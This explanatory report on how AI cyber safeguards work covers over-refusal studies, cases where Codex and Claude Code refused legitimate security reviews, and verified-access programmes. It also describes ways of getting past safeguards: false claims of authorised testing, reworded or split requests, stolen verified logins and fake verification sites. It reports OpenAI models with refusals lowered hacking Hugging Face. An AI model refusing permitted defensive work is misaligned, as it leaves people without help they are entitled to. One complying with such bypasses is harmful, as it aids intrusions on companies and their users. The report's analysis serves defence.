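The best-known case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. This meant sending a model many real attack commands and exploits, and the commercial models' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

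This was a mistake by Anthropic's own categories for Fable, which count log analysis and responding to a break-in as benign use. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the team's machines. The blocks did not stop the investigation, and Hugging Face has not said how long they delayed it. A company with less hardware and less experience of open-weight models would probably have lost more time.

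Hugging Face called this an "asymmetry problem", because its attacker had no usage policy to obey. It did not yet know that the attacker was a group of OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its production classifiers to measure how well they could hack. The case is therefore good evidence of the harm that false positives do, but it does not show a criminal evading a block by switching models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

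Other complaints involve less urgent work. Ng (2026), in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, describes asking Claude Code and Codex to review the security of OpenWorker, an AI agent his team had released. Codex mapped out possible attacks and then refused to go further, while Claude Code wanted to hand the job to a weaker model. The team finished the review with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng sees no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could send the same files with the same request, and neither product could tell who had written them. (Ng also campaigns for open-weight models, so he has a stake in the argument.)

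Helton (2026) describes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how the new safeguards blocked a request he made in April, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.7. He had asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. The error message included instructions for applying for verified access, which he got a few days later. It also included a suggestion to try a Sonnet model from May 2025.

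Some professionals now avoid the newer models. A security practitioner named Krell told SC Media that he still uses Opus 4.6 because the safeguards on later models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code.

### How often safeguards block legitimate work

Complaints from people who get blocked can't show how common the problem is, because people who don't get blocked have nothing to report. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional hackers. AI models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and 43.8% of those about hardening a system, which means closing off ways to attack it. These figures count evasive or watered-down answers as refusals and come from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to current products.

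The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. When the researchers removed the claim and left the task unchanged, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The man in the OALABS case lied about having permission and usually got help.

Newer models are just as inconsistent about this. Saebo and colleagues added innocent explanations to their test requests, such as a lab assignment or a penetration test for a client. GPT-5.6 Terra then refused between 20.8% and 50.6% of risky requests, down from 54.5% without the explanations. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it helped with fewer of the safe ones. Giving an explanation that the model can't check may therefore help a liar get past Terra's safeguards, and it may make Opus less likely to help an honest user.

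*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.5, the attacker's main model, and GPT-5.2, a model closely related to his other one. The researchers set up harmless practice servers that appeared under the web addresses of real organisations. Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 refused all of them. Refusing was reasonable given the addresses, but the agents could have checked what servers they actually led to. In a more realistic test, the researchers added vulnerable pages to real websites. This time Opus 4.5 never refused, and GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time.

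Opus 4.5 therefore made both kinds of error, which the researchers attribute to its reliance on the address it was given. Making such a model more cautious would stop some attacks but also block more work on practice servers. Teaching it to examine the target first might reduce both errors.

The most recent figures come from Saebo and colleagues, who tested seven closed models, which people can use only through a provider. Five refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The researchers counted a request as safe if it asked for an explanation of a flaw or for a demonstration that leaves an attacker with most of the work.

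The result depends heavily on whether demonstrations count as safe. GPT-6 Astra refused 28% of the requests classed as safe, and nearly all of the ones it refused asked for demonstrations. If demonstrations counted as risky, its error rate would be about 1%. Opus 5.5's error rate would still be high, because it also refused roughly half of the requests that only asked it to find and explain a flaw in some code.

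About 99.5% of the closed models' refusals in this study came from the provider's filters or from a switch to another model. A system card that reports only how often the model itself refuses could therefore miss most of the blocking that users experience.

System cards show that refusing more attacks can mean helping less with legitimate work. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. hugobowne, in *Claude Code*, reproduces Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94% of malicious requests and helped with 97.47% of the dual-use and harmless ones, while Mythos Preview refused 96.72% and helped with 92.75%. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, because Opus 4.5 with its added protections refused more malicious requests than Mythos Preview and helped with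 more of the others on what appears to be the same test, although Anthropic ran the two models under different settings.

Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, so if one session in twenty involved a sensitive subject (a made-up number), Fable could block nearly all of those sessions and still stay under 5%. Outside tests suggest something like this happens. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

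### Which blocks would cost defenders least

A block does more harm the more often honest people need what it forbids. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) suggests judging a request by its technical content rather than the user's stated purpose. In this framework, the risk depends on how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do and how much skill it would otherwise take. The framework weighs that risk against how much the answer would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it.

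One of their examples is a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download them and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request with one introduction and complied with another, though the actions were identical. Experts rated the request as moderately risky and unusual in legitimate work, so a provider could block it with little harm to defenders. Blocking requests to rank victims by ransom would also do defenders little harm, but blocking exploit writing would affect nearly every penetration tester.

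Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get around such a policy by splitting the job across several requests, so they recommend adding controls that assess requests together.

### Whether a blocked attacker can switch models

The argument in Sergei's note depends on attackers being able to switch to another model, which makes blocking less effective against them. Honest users can switch too, as Hugging Face and Ng did, so blocking also harms them less. But a company may need approval to use a new model, and it may have to find one during an attack. SANS, a security training organisation, advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need it.

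Open-weight models are now good enough for much of what this attacker did. Saebo and colleagues gave GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the source code of vulnerable programs and descriptions of the flaws. The three models almost never refused and completed 59–64% of the risky tasks. Opus 4.8 completed 21.6% and GPT-5.6 Terra 41.4%, largely because their refusals counted as failures. The attacker relied on published flaws, so these tasks are fairly similar to his exploit writing. They don't cover the rest of a break-in, such as choosing targets and searching a victim's network.

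An "abliterated" model is an open-weight model that someone has altered to remove its refusals. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared abliterated and ordinary versions of a DeepSeek and a GLM model on two sets of hacking tasks. In one set, the abliterated GLM solved 36 of 120 tasks and the ordinary version solved 22. The other three comparisons showed no clear difference. One likely reason is that the ordinary versions seldom refuse, so an attacker would gain little from removing their refusals.

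A developer that releases a model's files cannot monitor or block the model's users afterwards. Before release, it could try to make the model worse at hacking, for example by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data, but a model that is good at programming might still work out many hacking techniques without that material.

Check Point Research (2026) found criminals on forums recommending that others run open-weight models on their own machines to avoid monitoring. In the clearest case of an attacker switching models, a hacker in the Cisco Talos study moved to an uncensored model after a hosted one refused to examine a Telegram app. His agent then copied one app's database, which contained more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

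Even so, Axios says the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models. This could mean that open-weight models are less convenient or less capable, or just that the hackers had no reason to leave products that usually did what they asked. The sample also favours closed models, because Talos studied logs left by hosted AI tools. People who ran everything on their own hardware would be harder to find this way.

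### What would have stopped a novice

A refusal may only briefly delay an expert but lead a beginner to give up. Talos found that novices could get AI to build malicious tools but had trouble improving them. The man who controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, for example, had to argue with the model whenever his tool needed a repair.

The OALABS attacker wrote vague prompts and seems like someone this kind of friction might stop. But he persisted after the few blocks he met, and he knew how to copy agent installations between servers. He might have managed to set up another model, or asked Claude to do it for him. The logs don't show whether the friction would have stopped him, because Claude's safeguards never gave him much reason to switch models.

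Running a large model privately also takes expensive equipment. Zabihi and Pelaseyed used eight data-centre graphics processors for DeepSeek and four for GLM. An attacker can avoid this by renting access to an open-weight model, but then another company handles his requests and may keep records or apply its own filters. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, all ten of MiMo's refusals came from the company hosting the model.

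When attackers use hosted models, the provider can study their requests and close their accounts, even if it fails to block them. The provider can no longer do either if a block drives an attacker to a private model. The OALABS case is weak evidence for this benefit, because the logs came from the hijacked server, not from Anthropic or OpenAI, and a coding agent connected to an open-weight model could have left similar files there.

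The case for strict blocking is stronger for the most capable models, because attackers have no equally good replacement. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives GLM 5.2 a score of 51 on a general index of AI ability, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55. That gap may matter to someone looking for undiscovered flaws, but it would have mattered much less to this attacker, who did not need them.

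## How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have commented publicly on the 14 breaches. Help Net Security's article, published the day after the OALABS post, includes no statement from either company. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, also from June, and Kashif's article for the technology site BGR do not include one either.

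Anthropic and OpenAI may have acted privately. It is unclear whether they closed the accounts the attacker used, or whether anyone warned the 14 breached companies. The recovered logs would have given Anthropic a starting point for an investigation, because they include the dates of both the break-in on the developer's server and the copying of the installation. But it is unclear whether OALABS shared the logs with Anthropic.

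Anthropic was more open about a case it had discovered itself. When it disclosed a suspected Chinese state espionage campaign in November 2025, it said it had banned the attackers' accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, according to Fortune (2025). The company had less reason to publicise attacks by a careless amateur whom outsiders had caught.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes all the known activity in this case. None of the hacking cases in the report matches this one. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, so it might have caught this man and left him out.

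OpenAI also publishes misuse reports, and one of them could describe the hacker's Codex sessions without connecting them to OALABS. But he mostly asked Codex background questions, so he would be a strange choice for a case study.

### BGR's verdict

Kashif concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic are "largely at a loss on what to do". He argues that the companies have no real way to tell a legitimate researcher from a criminal. Restricting the models would take them away from the people who improve security, but leaving things as they are could be catastrophic.

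The argument depends on a claim in the editor's note of the OALABS post that even humans struggle to make this distinction. Kashif does not quote anyone at either company or discuss their schemes for verifying security professionals. Help Net Security is a little more cautious, saying that drawing a reliable line "may be an unsolvable problem".

Both are probably right about a model that has only the conversation as evidence. But by June the two companies had started to work around the problem by blocking risky requests by default and lifting some blocks for people whose identity and work they had checked.

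### What was already under way before the disclosure

OpenAI announced its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme on 5 February 2026, three days after the attacker broke into the developer's server and more than four months before the public heard of him.

In April OpenAI added access tiers, with stricter identity checks for more powerful tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that users in the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of its successor, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, on 7 May.

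Anthropic was more restrictive at first. It gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April because it considered the model too dangerous for a wide release. Its less powerful models already had a verification scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which Helton joined that month after Claude blocked his work.

On 9 June, a week before the OALABS post, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy the leading AI companies were converging on, and mentioned another Anthropic programme that was still pending. Some of what Anthropic introduced later in the year may therefore have been planned before more than a small group of people knew about this attacker.

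Both companies expanded their schemes after the disclosure, OpenAI in August and Anthropic in October. No public evidence shows that this case prompted either expansion. Anthropic announced its plans on 21 August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), which presents them as a way to help more security teams and also describes a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

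### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the need for the scheme with the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix a product or from someone who wants to break into it. OpenAI wanted its safeguards to cause less trouble for programmers fixing their own code. At the same time, it committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work.

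The scheme started with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model whose monitors rerouted suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2. Individuals who verified their identity on a web page could keep using the newer model for work that looked risky, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative to give a whole team the same access by default. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme.

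OpenAI hoped that very few people would need to join. It planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts, which would help because a developer whom the monitors had flagged by mistake could keep using the new model for unrelated work.

This is fairer to honest users, but it could help an attacker who rewords a blocked request, because a check that evaluates each request separately would not take the blocked one into account. However, OpenAI has kept its API suspensions for repeated suspicious activity.

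By late 2026 the scheme was part of a larger product called Daybreak and had two tiers. The Stack reported their introduction in August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, while Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and exploit writing. Red members can use models that OpenAI trained for security, but the most powerful of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

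Individuals can apply only for Blue. Blue makes no difference on OpenAI's newest general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where OpenAI reduces refusals only for Red members. On recent models, even approved users normally don't get the looser safeguards unless they turn them on for a request.

OpenAI reserves exploit development for the Red tier, but the Blue tier's safeguards did not prevent it in at least one test. In results OpenAI published in August, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue safeguards performed best on a difficult test of exploit writing within the standard limit of 300 turns.

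OpenAI has also tightened its login rules. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, approved users had to adopt a phishing-resistant login method from 1 June, such as a passkey, which a fake website cannot trick them into giving away. Since 1 October, OpenAI has required individual members to own a physical security key, a small device that confirms who is signing in. They can no longer sign in with a password or a code sent by text message.

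### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced its programme's original single level of access with three tiers, which apply to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models in those families. Existing members could keep their access to earlier models under their old terms.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, is the only one open to individuals. The table compares it with the other tiers and with OpenAI's, using both companies' rules from late November and early December.

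| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Login and key rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | Physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organisations | Single sign-on, which lets the employer control logins |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | A second login step, and API keys that expire within seven days |
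| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Phishing-resistant login on devices the organisation controls |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection |

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access members must use phishing-resistant login and can no longer use API keys. Anthropic recommends that they switch to a system in which a program proves its identity each time and receives a short-lived credential. The two higher tiers already require members to turn off API keys in Anthropic's developer console.

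Anthropic also requires members to let it store their data so it can monitor for misuse, except for organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. OpenAI treats data retention separately, so joining Daybreak does not by itself entitle a customer to have OpenAI keep no data.

An individual applying to join Defense Access shows a government photo ID and describes their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which leaves little time to investigate the description.

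Anthropic asks for much more before it grants Red Team Access. A small testing firm without industry accreditation has to be at least a year old, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply recent evidence of client work, such as a reference or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check against an independent source, such as a public registry, and says a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The AI-written engagement documents that this attacker gave Claude would probably not have satisfied these reviewers.

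These requirements exclude some honest people. A consultant who works alone cannot supply two certified testers, and so cannot get the exploit-writing tier through either company's normal application route. Firms that do security work for clients also need Anthropic's separate approval for that work. In early December, Red Team reviews were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still run into blocks.

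### A stolen login under the new rules

If the attacker had stolen the same web developer's login in December 2026 and used it with Opus 5.5, the login would not have come with loosened safeguards, because the developer built websites and would have had no obvious reason to join the Cyber Verification Program. The classifiers would have applied to him as they did to any other unverified user and, if they worked as intended, would have stopped him when he asked for an exploit.

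In February, by contrast, an ordinary Claude account was enough to hack with, even though its real owner was a web designer. The strongest argument for verified access is that it makes most stolen accounts much less useful to hackers.

He would then have needed an account with verified access. He could have applied for Defense Access under his own name by describing himself as a bug bounty hunter. He would then have had help checking reported flaws but, if the safeguards followed the rules, not writing exploits. Anthropic would also have had his ID on file. That would deter many criminals, but perhaps not him, since he had asked Claude to edit his résumé.

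He could instead have stolen a verified user's login. On individual and Team plans, the looser safeguards turn on automatically once Anthropic approves an application, and on a Team plan they cover every user. A thief who copied Claude Code from a salesperson's computer could therefore get the same access as the security team. Larger customers can limit access to particular roles or workspaces, and Anthropic advises them to do so.

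Phishing-resistant login might not have helped, because it protects sign-in, and this attacker copied a server on which the developer had already signed in. OpenAI's security keys have the same limitation unless Codex requires the key again before loosening the safeguards. Codex may do this, because individual members have to register a key specifically for Daybreak.

The seven-day limit on API keys would have made theft less convenient. A key taken during the break-in on 2 February would have expired by 9 February. But the attacker still had access to the developer's server on 16 February, when he copied all of it, so he could have taken the replacement key too. The system that Anthropic recommends from December has a similar weakness, because someone who controls the machine may be able to request new credentials from it.

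One of OpenAI's rules would have been more effective against the copying, but it applies to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted model, and would not have covered a web developer's account. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that, by default, the company accepts API requests for that model only from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance. Under that rule, the stolen installation would have stopped working when the attacker moved it to a different hosting company. He could still have used the original on the developer's server, but the owner would have had a better chance of noticing him there.

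Criminals are already trying to gain access to restricted models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking hacker who attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed.

The same hacker had a way to get past identity checks. He sent victims to fake verification sites that passed their details to a real one, and he captured the verified session when they completed the check. Anthropic does not say that he tried this on its own verification system, but the method shows why passing an ID check does not prove who will use the account afterwards.

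A good professional record is not conclusive either. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If this is true, he could have cited those bounties in an application for Defense Access.

### Why verified access does not help with older models

Verified access hinders an attacker only if the provider blocks unverified users from doing certain things. OpenAI's scheme was already running for most of the known campaign, but the attacker's two models most likely lacked the later blocks, so not having a verified account would have made little difference to him.

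The revised programmes still concentrate on recent models. Anthropic's new tiers begin with Opus 5.5, and the oldest model on OpenAI's list for Daybreak is GPT-5.5. Older models may still be protected, since a provider can add blocks to a model without letting verified users lift them. But if Opus 4.5 is still available without such blocks, someone with a stolen login could do much the same as the hacker did, however carefully Anthropic checks applicants for its newer models.

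### Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic also wants to learn about jailbreaks, tricks that get past its safeguards, before criminals use them widely. When it restored access to Fable 5 in July, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from the model. It also published a draft scale for rating the severity of each jailbreak.

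Anthropic calls this the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each step is supposed to be several times more serious than the last. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and kinds of attack does it work on?
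- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the trick into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker find or obtain the trick?

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the score for capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

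Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have rated highly. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every ordinary scanner can detect Log4Shell.

The claim of an authorised test would score very high on three of the four questions, because it worked on many targets and for most stages of an attack, took almost no skill, and was something anyone could think of. The fourth question is about capability gain, which Anthropic measures against tools that include public collections of exploits, and the attacker used the claim to exploit published flaws. Anthropic also asks whether a jailbreak helps experts as well as novices. A reviewer could reasonably give the claim a low score for capability gain, or even a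 zero, which would put it at the bottom of the scale.

That would be a strange rating for a trick that let an amateur breach 14 companies. This attacker benefited from having Claude choose the tools, run them and fix the errors, which an expert could have done without help. A reviewer could account for this by raising the final level, unless the rule for a zero score prevents it. Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism, so the way it scores help for novices may still change.

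Neither the scale nor the reporting programme would have stopped this attacker directly. The programme covers Fable 5, but he was using Opus 4.5. At most, it could have alerted Anthropic to a similar trick on a newer model.

### What Anthropic found on its newest models

Anthropic's September report makes a stronger claim about those newer models. It says that the hackers in its cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos". Anthropic mentions the safeguards on Mythos, which it says greatly reduce the model's ability to perform harmful hacking tasks. (There was one case of misuse outside hacking, in which someone illicitly used one of these models' answers to train another model.)

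The finding fits the idea that stricter safeguards work, but few people had these models for long. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, so the public had it for less than 12 of the roughly 39 weeks the report covers. Access was also interrupted until Anthropic restored it in July. Mythos Preview came out in April, initially for about 40 organisations, and a criminal would have had little opportunity to use it without breaking into one of those organisations.

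Criminals who could get what they wanted from Opus also had no reason to try to get past the classifiers on Fable. The absence of known attacks on the newer models could therefore mean that the safeguards led attackers to use older ones, as this man was already doing.

Finally, someone who got past Fable's classifiers by making an attack look like ordinary programming might also have got past the monitoring. The statement would be more convincing if Anthropic also published how often its monitors catch attacks that testers carry out with Fable, and how long detection takes.

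Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case the report describes. In the ShinyHunters cases, it banned the accounts it had linked to the hackers and contacted the authorities, industry partners and victims. By then, the hackers had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and reached systems with tens of millions of airline passenger records.
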